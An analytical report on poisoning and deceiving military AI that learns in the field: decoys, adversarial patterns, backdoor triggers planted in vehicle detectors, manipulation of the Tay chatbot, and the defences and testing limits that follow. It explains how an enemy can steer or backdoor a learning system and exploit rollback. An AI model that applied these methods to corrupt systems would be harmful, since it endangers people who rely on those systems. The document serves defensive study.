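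In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers. Observers first suggested that the tyres were there to stop small drones or to disguise the aircraft's heat. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation, saying that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Some missiles find their target by comparing what their camera sees with stored pictures, and an aircraft covered in tyres no longer looks much like the stored picture. The tyres might therefore make such missiles miss, but public sources don't show how often this has happened.

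An enemy can do all of this without changing a model. Putting tyres on aircraft is evasion, and the wooden launchers fooled whichever people or software chose the targets. A missile seeker with a fixed library of pictures stays just as vulnerable until someone adds pictures of aircraft with tyres on them.

The results of decoy campaigns are hard to establish even after the war. In 1991 coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the US Air Force's official survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Some of the targets were decoys, and others were probably lorries. After the bombing of Kosovo in 1999, NATO said it had confirmed hits on 93 tanks. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that an unreleased US Air Force investigation had found 14 destroyed tanks, but NATO stood by its figure. An enemy that poisoned a learning system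 would have as much difficulty measuring its success, and so would a defender who investigated afterwards. Historians may still disagree decades later, as with the V-1 reports.

Decoys can affect what a model learns when footage of them becomes training data. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, states that thousands of drone-camera videos of successful strikes are now used to train computer-vision models. When a drone explodes on its target, its video ends at impact, so whoever labels it may never see that the target was made of wood. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 clips labelled "rocket launcher" show wooden copies. A model trained on them would learn to identify the copies as launchers, and a drone using it would be more likely to attack one. The enemy would have poisoned the model unintentionally,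 since it built the copies to attract missiles.

Decoys may also help the defender. Zhang and colleagues note that false alarms caused by deception give a defender examples to train against immediately. Whether a decoy helps or harms the next model depends on whether someone recognises it.

### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack outdoors. They took a Jeep to a remote desert site, attached printed patterns designed to confuse object detectors, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, analysed the video. The attacker had complete knowledge of all three detectors.

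When the researchers added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed versions had much less effect. At about 100 feet they made the detectors treat the Jeep as two objects, but above that height the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. To fool surveillance from realistic distances, an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields, which it could use only around targets that rarely move. Even if a pattern on a moving vehicle worked in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would correctly identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the gaps could be longer.

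The team also simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on imaging radar. One-foot reflectors placed on the vehicles reduced a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56.

Retraining solved the problem in that simulation, but it could also enable a different attack. An enemy could fix reflectors to its vehicles until the defender retrains the detector, then spread reflectors over empty fields. The original detector ignored reflectors at random places, but the retrained one might have learned to treat a bright spot as a sign of a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing it for this.

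Crude attacks often worked better than sophisticated ones. One system identified speakers from voice recordings with an average accuracy of 82%. A sophisticated attack with inaudible changes reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The sophisticated attack also failed when the researchers played the altered audio into a microphone and transmitted it by radio. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

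The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly notes that academic attacks may fail under real conditions, and that an attacker with network access will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system more practical. Zhang and colleagues argued that an enemy inside the network could do more destructive things than alter pixels. Staging scenes mainly appeals to an enemy that has failed to get into the network.

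RAND's results apply to some kinds of poisoning more than others. Attacks that rely on carefully computed images, such as most of those on networks that adapt during use, would have the same trouble with distance, angle and light. Flying a drone at a chosen height or switching off a transmitter doesn't depend on a camera picking up a fine pattern, so RAND's tests offer little evidence about slow drift, faked results or feigned habits. RAND also didn't test deception with decoys, because it lacked time and money and the sponsor preferred to study hiding.

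### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested poisoning on pictures of military vehicles. Few military image collections are public, so they built their own from online sources, with 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

Their attacker adds a small coloured square to a share of the training images and changes the labels on those images to "military truck", so that the detector learns to report a truck whenever the square appears. The team tested two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, with nine sizes of square. The table shows the range of results across the sizes. The last column gives the F1 score on clean images, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. When trained without poisoned images, both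 detectors scored about 94 or 95.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Marked test images misread as trucks | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |

The attack either did little or did so much damage that a tester with correctly labelled images would notice. The detectors also misread unmarked images as trucks, often at least as frequently as marked ones. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the wrong labels, rather than the square, probably caused most of the errors. The size of the square made no consistent difference, so an attacker would need trial and error to find a good combination, and would rarely have the chance.

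An enemy in the field would be in a weaker position than this attacker because it couldn't write labels and would have to paint the square on real objects. The researchers inserted their square digitally and don't know whether a physical one would have the same effect. They chose this type of attack because an enemy could at least use a painted square in the field.

Liezenga and colleagues varied only the share of poisoned images in one small collection, so their experiment also doesn't show how the attack would scale. A fifth of that collection is about 290 images, and a fifth of a million would be 200,000, which no enemy could stage. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a trigger in a language model hardly grew with the amount of clean text. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of image detectors.

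They also built AutoDetect, a tool that looks for the squares. It uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs. Because those photographs contained no such squares, the network reconstructs that part of the picture badly, and the tool flags images with an unusually large error in one place. On the military images it scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It needed only 99 clean military images for calibration, few enough for someone to check by hand.

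The tool struggled to detect squares of 15 by 15 pixels and barely detected those of 10 by 10. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small squares can poison a model. Yet the most successful attack on YOLOv10 at the 30% level, which caused the model to misread 39% of marked images, used the smallest square. Slightly larger squares did far worse, so the result may be a fluke. The tool looks for things out of place in a picture, so it would have nothing to flag in a photograph of a well-made wooden launcher.

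### Combat footage that several armies train on

In 2026 Ukraine began sharing annotated combat data with its partners so they could train their own models. People have marked and identified the objects in each image. Countries that have not fought a large war recently would find such footage hard to get any other way. Most of it shows the enemy, who can choose what to put in front of the cameras.

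Ukraine retrains its models between missions, after people have annotated the images, which gives the defender time to find staged scenes. The volume of footage also helps against an enemy trying to shift an average, though perhaps much less against one trying to plant a trigger. But annotators working from a few seconds of shaky video will sometimes label a decoy as a tank.

Sharing data also spreads mistakes. If five countries train detectors on the same mislabelled decoys, all five detectors may pick decoys over real targets, and comparing the detectors won't reveal the error. *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, warns that militaries and civilian organisations mix and reuse datasets, so poisoned data meant for one military system can spread to civilian infrastructure or humanitarian work.

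None of this is evidence that an enemy has deliberately tampered with Ukraine's data. Russian decoys and disguised vehicles will appear in the footage whether or not Russia has considered their effect on training data.

### Tay, and the missing military case

The best-known public case of strangers changing how a deployed system behaves is still Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Users got it to post racist abuse within hours of its release. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability in detail.

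How much of this behaviour Tay had learned is still disputed. Many of its worst posts appeared because users told it to repeat what they wrote, which required no learning. Other offensive replies came without such a request, and Tay may have learned them from earlier conversations. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of reply apart without Microsoft's records. Vassilev and colleagues count the case as poisoning, but some of it was closer to evasion.

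Tay's users also had advantages that an enemy in the field lacks. Microsoft had advertised that Tay learned from conversation, and users could see at once from its public replies whether an attempt to manipulate it had worked.

A more recent civilian case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade-press article from ExecutiveGov, reports that researchers have described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and that popular chatbots have cited its sites. The citations don't prove that the propaganda changed any model, because a chatbot may cite a site it has just found through a web search. The article also reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models, whose makers train them partly on public web pages.

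As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an enemy poisoning a military system that was learning in the field. Public sources mostly contain warnings. INSS calls data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability". Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses it as something the United States might do to its adversaries and should expect from them, and gives examples of what contaminated data could do to a targeting model.

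The absence of publicly known poisoning attacks is weak evidence that poisoning is hard. Few military systems are publicly known to learn during missions, so there have been few chances to poison one. An enemy that succeeded would say nothing so that it could keep using the method. The victim might classify the incident or never recognise it.

Manipulation would be difficult to recognise. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office published on 29 September, analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It found that a fragile model's ordinary failures are hard to tell apart from deliberate attacks, which leaves room for miscalculation between states. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts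 to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account doesn't suggest that an enemy planted the error, but a planted error might have looked the same to the analysts.

RAND also concluded that attacks on AI may shift the balance between attack and defence towards the attacker. This doesn't contradict the 2022 study, which tested whether certain attacks work. The later study used scenarios to explore what would follow if attacks succeeded, so it can't show how likely success is.

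Kunertova's report for the Atlantic Council draws on interviews and a closed workshop, so it too records expert judgement rather than measurements. It finds that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerabilities compared with existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow as forces depend on it more. The experts thought the most likely attacks were blinding surveillance sensors, feeding algorithms misinformation that fits no pattern, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They did not include gradually teaching a system something false. They considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms.

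The experts' ranking makes sense for the systems armies use now, most of which don't learn during a mission. Jamming a sensor works against those systems too, and the attacker can see sooner whether it worked. But the experts were judging attacks on military AI in general, so their ranking gives little guidance on systems that update themselves in the field.

RAND recommends that governments review significant attacks on AI systems to identify their causes, and share what they learn with allies. For a learning system, such a review would need a record of what the system observed and how each update changed it. Without that record, investigators could examine the failed model but could not tell which flights' data had caused the failure.

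## Defences inside the learning loop and what they cost

Most defences against poisoning limit how much a system learns from the data it receives. They cap its updates, reject some of its examples, or delay an update until other evidence supports it. This also slows the system's response to real changes.

### Taking smaller steps

The simplest defence is to limit the size of each update. A sensor that gives each new track a weight of 1/n moves its average by at most r/n per poisoned track, where r is the radius of the band it accepts. The same weight determines how fast it follows a real change. If all traffic moves to a new height, each track closes 1/n of the remaining gap, so the sensor needs about 0.69n tracks to close half of it (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). For the height sensor, with r equal to 1,000 metres and 20 ordinary tracks a day, the figures are:

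| Weight of a new track | Furthest one drone can move the average | Tracks needed to absorb half of a real change | Time that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 metres | 7 | 8 hours |
| 1/20 | 50 metres | 14 | 16 hours |
| 1/100 | 10 metres | 69 | 3½ days |
| 1/200 | 5 metres | 139 | 7 days |

Halving the exposure always doubles the delay, because the step size multiplied by the number of tracks is about 0.69r whatever n is. Smaller steps work well against a short burst. The eleven drones before dawn, which could push a fast-learning sensor past recovery, would move the slowest-learning sensor in the table by less than 100 metres. But the limit on slow drift depends only on the enemy's share of the traffic, so smaller steps don't reduce the drift a patient enemy can eventually cause.

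Designers can limit how far an enemy can move the average by tying it to a fixed value. Bose, Lessard and colleagues analyse an update rule like the height sensor's in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), with an extra term that pulls the estimate back towards a fixed point at every step. For the height sensor, that point could be the approved average of 3,000 metres. If the fixed point pulls as strongly as a new track does, an enemy that supplies half the tracks can move the average by at most 333 metres. Without the extra term, there is no limit. The drawback is that the sensor never fully adapts to real changes. If ordinary traffic moves down permanently by 600 metres, the average falls by only 300 until people approve a new fixed point.

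Bose and colleagues also showed how to calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the average harm that any attacker can do in the long run, even one that watches every update and adapts. Earlier certificates covered only attackers who altered the data in advance. A designer can then choose the settings that minimise

(expected error without an attack) + κ × (certified worst case)

where κ expresses how much everyday accuracy the designer will give up for safety. They worked this out for averages and for linear classifiers. The calculation needs the probability that any given observation comes from the attacker, and on a battlefield the enemy decides that.

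### Filtering out unusual examples

A filter lets the system learn only from examples that pass a test. The height sensor already filters its tracks by learning only from those inside its band, but the band moves with the average. If the sensor learned only from tracks within 300 metres of a fixed height of 3,000 metres, an enemy flying one drone for every four ordinary flights could lower the average by 60 metres instead of 250.

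Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when such filters stop an attacker. Their learner is a linear classifier that updates after every example, and their attacker knows exactly what the filter accepts. They began with a strong attacker, who sees the whole data stream in advance, can insert up to K examples anywhere in it, and wants the final classifier to match a target.

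Their simplest attack adds examples that point from the current weights towards the target weights. Each one closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so the attacker needs only about

K = C log(λ/ε)

examples, where λ is the size of the target weights, ε is the miss the attacker will tolerate, and C depends on the learning rate and on how large an example may be. If a filter lets this attack through, the defence is in the "easy" regime, meaning easy for the attacker. It is in the "hard" regime if no number of examples can reach the target.

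What matters most is whether the filter accepts weak examples that point the attacker's way. In their experiments the features are centred, so an example near zero resembles the average of all the data and belongs clearly to neither class. An attacker who can use such examples can push the weights gently in any direction. The four defences differ in how well they keep these examples out:

| Defence | What the learner accepts | When poisoning is fast | When it is impossible |
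|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Any example below a set overall size | Always | Never |
| Labelling by someone else | Any example below that size, with a label the attacker doesn't choose | When weak examples pointing the attacker's way get the label the attacker needs | When everything the labeller produces lies in a convex region with nothing in the attacker's direction |
| Distance to the class average | Examples close enough to the average of their class | When "close enough" includes the zero point | When the limit is tight and both class averages point away from the attacker's target |
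| Slab | The same, but measuring distance only along the line joining the two class averages | When the accepted range includes the zero point | When it excludes the zero point and the attacker's change runs against that line |

Between the two regimes, the outcome can depend on details such as the size of the attacker's examples. In one constructed case, an attacker that could choose any size needed only one example. An attacker limited to examples of size 10 needed at least 8, and one limited to size 20 needed at least 551. The learner changes little in response to an example it already classifies correctly with great confidence, so oversized examples have little effect.

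An enemy in the field most resembles the attacker who can't choose labels. But the analysis assumes that the labelling function stays the same, while a self-labelling system's labels shift as it learns. The distance filter and Slab both need a trusted reference set, because their class averages come from clean data that the attacker can't touch.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested three of the defences on four tasks: classifying breast tumours from nine measurements, sorting film reviews, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, and telling bags from sandals in small photographs. They left out the labelling defence because they had no suitable labelling functions. The attacker tried to reverse the classifier completely by adding 80 to 200 examples after a clean stream of 400 to 10,000. With loose filters, the attacker came close in most cases.

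Slab resisted poisoning best, staying in the hard regime even with settings that accepted 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The measured boundaries didn't always match the theory, because a strict filter can leave poisoning possible but make it require more examples than the attacker has. With the learning rate raised from 0.05 or less to 1, the attacks succeeded in those cases too.

### Why easy tasks are harder to poison

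Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also studied a weaker and more realistic attacker. This attacker sees only past data, can add examples only at positions fixed in advance, and tries to cause as many errors as possible on clean examples throughout the stream. Even the size limit can be good enough against this attacker if the task is easy to learn.

They proved this with two artificial tasks, in which the attacker supplies one example for every ten clean ones. In the easy task, each object has a single feature, +1 or −1, and its label is the sign of that feature. One clean example is enough to learn the task and can undo the damage from a poisoned one, so the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.

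The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example reveals the meaning of only one. A poisoned example can change 1,000 features at once, each by a small amount, and still meet the size limit. Small changes are enough because the classifier uses only the sign of each weight. The attacker can therefore corrupt the weights faster than clean data can correct them, and with a probability above 99% causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

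The real tasks showed the same pattern when 10% of the stream was poison. Errors were lowest on the tumour data, highest on the film reviews and in between on the pictures. With weak filters on the reviews, the attacker caused more errors than the number of poisoned examples it added. Slab was the most effective filter on all four tasks and kept errors low even at 20% poison. The best settings mostly accepted 70% or 90% of examples, because stricter ones rejected so much clean data that learning suffered.

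By this reasoning, a sensor that separates airliners from small drones by size and speed should be fairly safe to update in the field. A camera that has to tell a launcher from a good wooden copy would be at more risk, because it learns little from each clean example. The study can't show how much worse the camera would do, because it covers only linear classifiers and attackers who want to cause errors in general. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left neural networks, hidden triggers and attacks on particular targets to later work.

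Later researchers have looked for filters that need no initial clean data. *WAPP* assesses web requests partly by how many different sources send similar ones and how widely these are spread over time. With seven such signals, it scored 90% for resistance to poisoning, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests. An air-defence sensor could likewise accept a new pattern only after seeing it on several days and from several directions. The burst before dawn would fail this test, and an enemy would need a longer campaign to pass it. But the sensor would be equally slow to accept a new civil route.

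Liezenga and colleagues designed their tool to flag suspicious pictures without deleting them, because they may show a defender what an opponent is trying to do.

Filters usually rely on poison being a small fraction of the data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this reliance makes most standard defences unsuitable for a model that learns one task after another, and that no off-the-shelf alternative existed. An enemy that stages most of what a sensor sees in one quiet week creates the same problem.

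Defenders can also train the learner on poisoned examples they make themselves. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested this method, called adversarial training, on learners that process data streams from networked devices. At the highest poisoning rate, the best learners scored 0.90 out of 1 against flipped labels and 0.93 against added noise. Both attacks are crude, so these scores are weak evidence of how the learners would perform against an enemy that tailors its examples to them.

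### Testing each update on trusted examples

Defenders can also test an updated model before it replaces the current one. They run it on a trusted reference set, a collection of examples whose origin they know, and discard the update if the results get worse.

For the height sensor, the set might include a recorded aircraft at 1,950 metres that must always raise an alert. Learning from the first drone at 2,100 metres would shift the band to include that aircraft, so the sensor would cancel the update. The check would also block this shift if ordinary traffic really had moved lower, until people revised the set.

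A defender's set of examples protects only against the blind spots it covers. If a blind spot created by an enemy affects 1% of cases, a set of 200 examples drawn at random has an 87% chance of including at least one of those cases. If the blind spot affects only an aircraft type that the defender has never recorded, the chance is zero.

A defender can check the size of each update without a reference set, but this check can preserve earlier damage. Suppose that unnoticed drift has lowered the average to 2,700 metres, and the defender then rejects any week of data that would move it by more than 200 metres. A clean week with traffic at 3,000 would move it by 300, so the sensor rejects the clean data and keeps the error. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this an attribution dilemma, because a large update can come from a poisoned batch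 or from a clean one correcting earlier poison.

One proposed defence compares the two most recent updates in a way that cancels out everything the model learned before them. For a simple average, this means comparing the latest two batches of data. Two clean weeks of data are similar, so the sensor accepts the second even though it moves the average a long way.

Hu and Duan proved that with this check, learning still converges if the attacker poisons only a limited number of batches, however badly. They also have a defence for an attacker who poisons a steady share of batches with limited noise that averages out to zero. But if the attacker poisons a steady share and shifts the data in a consistent direction, there are cases where no method that restrains updates can guarantee convergence, even when each shift is small. In those cases, the shifts look statistically the same as real changes.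 Staged flights and feigned habits are shifts of this kind. A particular system might still cope, but its designers couldn't prove it from the data stream alone.

### Evidence from other sensors and units

A defender needs evidence from outside the stream that helps to show which changes are real in order to avoid the trade-off between safety and speed. Suppose the height sensor can compare each track with flight plans filed with air traffic control, and gives confirmed tracks a weight of 1/10 and all others 1/100. The average still adjusts to half of a real change in civil traffic within about seven tracks, but a drone now moves it by at most 10 metres. If all the ordinary traffic has flight plans, an enemy that supplies half of the tracks can hold the average only 100 metres below its proper value.

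This works as long as the enemy can't obtain or copy a flight plan. It also needs confirmed traffic, which is scarce in a war zone. Without it, the sensor learns as slowly as any other sensor with a weight of 1/100.

A second sensor is a common suggestion, but it helps only if it measures something that reveals the deception. It can expose a wooden launcher that looks real on camera but gives off no heat, but not the drone at 2,100 metres, which really is flying at that height. For a jammer, useful evidence would be something harder for the enemy to fake than silence, such as whether the units on the jammed link fail to move as ordered.

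Requiring sensors to agree also discards good examples. If three sensors each recognise a new type of vehicle 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three agree on only 34% of sightings, so the system takes about three times as long to collect the same number of examples as it would if it kept every sighting. The discarded examples tend to be the difficult ones that the system most needs.

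Robust averaging uses the other units as a check on each one. In the simplest version, the server takes the median (the middle value) of all the units' updates instead of the mean. If nine units report almost no change and a captured one reports +10, the median hardly moves. But if two of the ten meet a new kind of drone and correctly report +1 each, the median hardly moves then either, and the fleet doesn't learn about the drone until about half its units have met it. The server can't tell those two units from two captured ones, though analysts who look at their recordings might.

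### Learners that tolerate some faked results

A system that learns from the results of its own actions needs different protection, because a faked failure looks exactly like a real one and a filter has nothing to catch. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, asked how well a learner can do if someone falsifies a limited number of results. They had click fraud and fake reviews in mind. They measure the falsification by the total corruption

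C = Σₜ maxₐ | reported result of option a − true result of option a |

where t runs over the rounds. If results are just success or failure, C is the number of rounds in which the adversary faked anything.

Ordinary learners are easy to mislead because they decide most things in a short early phase, when a few false results can rule out the best option for good. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a learner at different speeds and choose at random which one acts. A slow copy acts rarely, so it receives only a small share of the false results, and when it rules out an option the faster copies must drop that option too. With K options, T rounds and a permitted failure probability δ, the regret, or lost payoff, is at most of the order of

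Σₐ [ (K C ln(KT/δ) + ln T) / Δₐ ] × ln(KT/δ)

where Δₐ is the gap between option a and the best, and the sum covers the options that aren't best. The learner doesn't need to know C. Its loss grows in proportion to C, and Lykouris and colleagues proved that any learner with the usual low regret under honest conditions must accept growth of this kind.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) later reduced the extra loss to the order of KC, without dividing by the gaps. With five options, four of which trail the best by 0.1, each faked result counts about 200 times in the older formula and 5 times in the newer one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner works in periods of increasing length, bases its choices in each period on results from the one before, and never drops an option permanently. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and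 Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists a bound by Zimmert and Seldin in which the extra loss is of the order of C alone. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), a separate, added loss of this sort has become the standard benchmark.

These guarantees assume that the adversary decides what to fake before it knows which option the learner will pick, so random choices protect the learner. But a jammed enemy feels the jamming before it decides whether to go silent. Wang, Zuo and colleagues studied this stronger attacker in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024). If the learner knows C in advance, its extra loss is of the order of KC. If it doesn't, the best they achieved was an extra KC² on top of √(KT). They also restate an earlier result that an attacker with a budget of about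 R can ruin a learner that loses R when nobody interferes, so the faster a system learns without interference, the smaller the budget needed to mislead it.

Their method for a known C tries the options in turn and drops one when its average falls below the leader's by more than

2 × ( √( ln(2KT/δ) / N ) + C/N )

where N is the number of trials of each. For the jammer with technique A (80% success) and technique B (60%), take 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05. On average figures, a jammer that expects no faking drops B after about 1,360 trials of each technique, at a cost of about 270 missed disruptions. One that allows for 210 faked results needs about 4,600 trials of each and misses about 920, even if the enemy never fakes anything. In return, the enemy has to hide about 890 of A's successes to get A dropped, where 120 would otherwise have done.

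An enemy willing to hide 120 successes may well hide 890. In click fraud, most clicks come from honest users, which limits C, but every result the jammer receives comes from the enemy's own transmitter. If the designers allow for 1,000 faked results, the jammer needs over 10,000 trials of each technique and never reaches a decision. A bound on C makes more sense when faking harms the enemy, for instance if each feigned failure leaves an enemy unit out of contact while it is under attack. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which extends the theory to rewards that change adversarially, still assumes the learner knows the corruption budget in advance.

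### Trial runs, resets and rollback

A defender can run a new version of a model alongside the old one, on the same data but without letting it act, and compare the two before switching. The WAPP team similarly replays legitimate and malicious traffic through the firewall before enforcing a new rule. The team also gives each rule a confidence score, but the score turned out to reflect mainly how much data supported the rule and was a poor guide to whether the rule was safe, so the team regards the replay as necessary.

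A trial run needs about 300 tracks to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of tracks. In a sector with 20 tracks a day, that takes 15 days. If the fault is a blind spot that the enemy is saving for an assault, no track during the trial will show it. Trial runs also work poorly for jammers, because a version that isn't acting produces no evidence of whether its choices would have worked.

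Running a fast and a slow learner side by side is more useful against drift. Suppose two copies of the height sensor learn from the same accepted tracks, but one gives each track a weight of 1/10 and the other 1/200. After the enemy's ten flights, the fast copy has dropped by 1,000 metres and the slow one by about 70. If the sensor alerts an analyst whenever the two differ by more than 300 metres, the fourth flight triggers an alert. An enemy that keeps the difference just under 300 metres can still lower the fast copy by 1,000 metres, but it needs about 450 flights with no other traffic in between. Real changes also trigger alerts, which take up analysts' time, while the fast copy keeps adapting.

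Resets return the system to an approved version at intervals, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. Random timing makes them harder to evade. If the defender resets the sensor every tenth day, an enemy that knows the schedule can start a nine-day campaign just after a reset and always finish it. If there is instead a 10% chance of a reset each day, the campaign has a 39% chance of finishing before one occurs. A reset also erases whatever the system has correctly learned. The fast sensor relearns half of this in eight hours, but poisoning fades from it just as quickly without a reset, except after a runaway. The slow sensor stays poisoned for weeks, so it gains more from resets, but it needs a week to relearn half of what each one erases and would seldom catch up before the next.

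Rollback is a reset that people order once they suspect a problem, and it requires a version from before the poisoning. If the defender keeps daily copies for a week and the drift began nine days ago, every copy contains some of it. Storing the tracks as well allows a better repair, because analysts can remove the suspicious ones and recompute the average from the rest, which keeps what the system learned from genuine tracks. A neural network has to be retrained on the remaining tracks from the last clean copy, which takes longer.

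The enemy can also exploit frequent rollback. When the defender's sensors start to recognise a new enemy drone, the enemy can stage a deliberately obvious poisoning attempt. If analysts respond by restoring last month's version of the model, the sensors will no longer recognise the drone.

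## Testing and approving a system that the enemy can change

Resets and rollbacks restore a version of the system that people have approved. That approval depends largely on tests, and a test result describes only the version that was tested. A system that learns during a mission becomes a different version at its first update, and the enemy can influence how it changes.

### What a passed test covers

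Suppose testers fly 300 aircraft past the height sensor at about 1,950 metres, just below the edge of its approved band, and the sensor raises an alert for every one. They can then be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such aircraft, by the same arithmetic as for a trial run.

That confidence is justified only while the sensor stays the same. One drone at 2,100 metres lowers the edge to 1,910 metres, and the sensor would then miss all 300. The testers had no warning of this because they counted alerts without recording how far each aircraft was below the edge. An aircraft at 1,950 metres is 50 metres below the original edge, so a single update can leave it undetected, while one at 1,000 metres has a margin of a kilometre. Testers need to record these margins as well as the results when a system will change after testing.

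An enemy can also get past a tested frozen model by finding an input that the testers didn't try. But testers can search a frozen model for as long as they like, and the weak spots they find stay the same, whereas those in a system that learns change after the search has ended.

### Why steering is worse than drift

Any learning system drifts away from its tested version, even in peacetime. Weather and seasons move it without regard to where it fails, whereas an enemy picks the direction. Let p(s) be the share of time the system would spend in state s under ordinary conditions, and f(s) its failure rate in that state. Then

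failure rate under ordinary drift = Σ p(s) f(s)

failure rate under a steering enemy ≈ the largest f(s) it can reach

Suppose a system has 100 possible states, all equally common in ordinary use. It misses 1% of targets in 99 of them and 90% in the last. Without enemy interference, its average miss rate is 1.9%, which might well be acceptable, but an enemy that can steer it into the last state raises the rate to 90%. Testers who tried 20 states at random would have an 80% chance of not testing that one.

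An enemy can push the height sensor's average much further than ordinary traffic would. Suppose ordinary flights scatter around 3,000 metres with a standard deviation of 300. If each new track has a weight of one tenth, the sensor's average varies with a standard deviation of about 69 metres. After watching it for a few months, testers might decide to test every average between 2,800 and 3,200 metres, which covers nearly all of this variation. Ordinary traffic would practically never produce an average of 2,500, which is more than seven standard deviations below the mean. The enemy can produce it with five flights in a row at the edge of the band.

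### Testing the learning rule instead

If each version of a system is out of date as soon as it learns, testers could instead test the learning rule that produces the versions. This is much more work, because each trial involves giving the system a series of observations and then checking how it has changed, while a trial of a frozen model involves only one observation and one response.

If a track can have one of ten heights, testing a sensor that no longer learns takes ten trials. A learning sensor that has processed 20 tracks could have received any of 10²⁰ sequences of heights, since the order of the tracks matters. A computer that tested a billion sequences a second would need more than 3,000 years to test them all.

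Testers can sample campaigns instead, but this takes far longer than sampling flights. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of ten-day campaigns would corrupt the sensor, they would need about 300 trial campaigns without a failure, which would take over eight years of flying at one sensor. Simulation avoids the wait, but the claim would still cover only campaigns like the simulated ones, and the enemy can design a different kind.

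It is better for testers to act as the enemy and look for the most damaging campaign. For the height sensor they already know what that campaign is, because Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker does best by placing every point at the edge of what the sensor accepts. Nobody has such a proof for a neural network that adapts in use, so another attack may succeed where one has failed. A tester who tried only the older attacks would have passed several of Su and colleagues' networks, but the new attacks roughly doubled the average error.

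### What a bound on reachable states would have to prove

A mathematical proof could replace the search. It would start from a set R of states that includes the approved one, and would have to establish two things:

- No observation, whatever the enemy stages, can take the system from a state in R to one outside it.
- In every state in R, the system does what its approval requires.

If both hold, the system still meets its requirements after any number of updates, and testers don't need to guess the enemy's plan.

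The height sensor as first described fails the first condition, because an enemy that supplies half of the tracks can push its average anywhere. Suppose the designers make the software reject any update that would take the average outside 2,700 to 3,300 metres. R is now that range, and the first condition holds because no update can move the average out of it. The lower edge of the band always lies between 1,700 and 2,300 metres, so every aircraft below 1,700 metres raises an alert, however many drones the enemy has flown. Between 1,700 and 2,300 metres, the response depends on what the sensor has learned, so approval can't guarantee what it will be.

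If the approval requires an alert for everything below 1,900 metres, this range is too wide and the designers have to keep the average from falling below 2,900 metres. The sensor can then follow a real fall in traffic for only 100 metres before people have to step in. The bound lets the people who approve the sensor see the trade-off between safety and adaptation in advance, but doesn't remove it.

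This is a stronger guarantee than the certificate that Bose and colleagues calculate, which limits average harm over the long run and depends on the enemy's share of the data. A sensor could stay within that limit and still fail completely during an assault.

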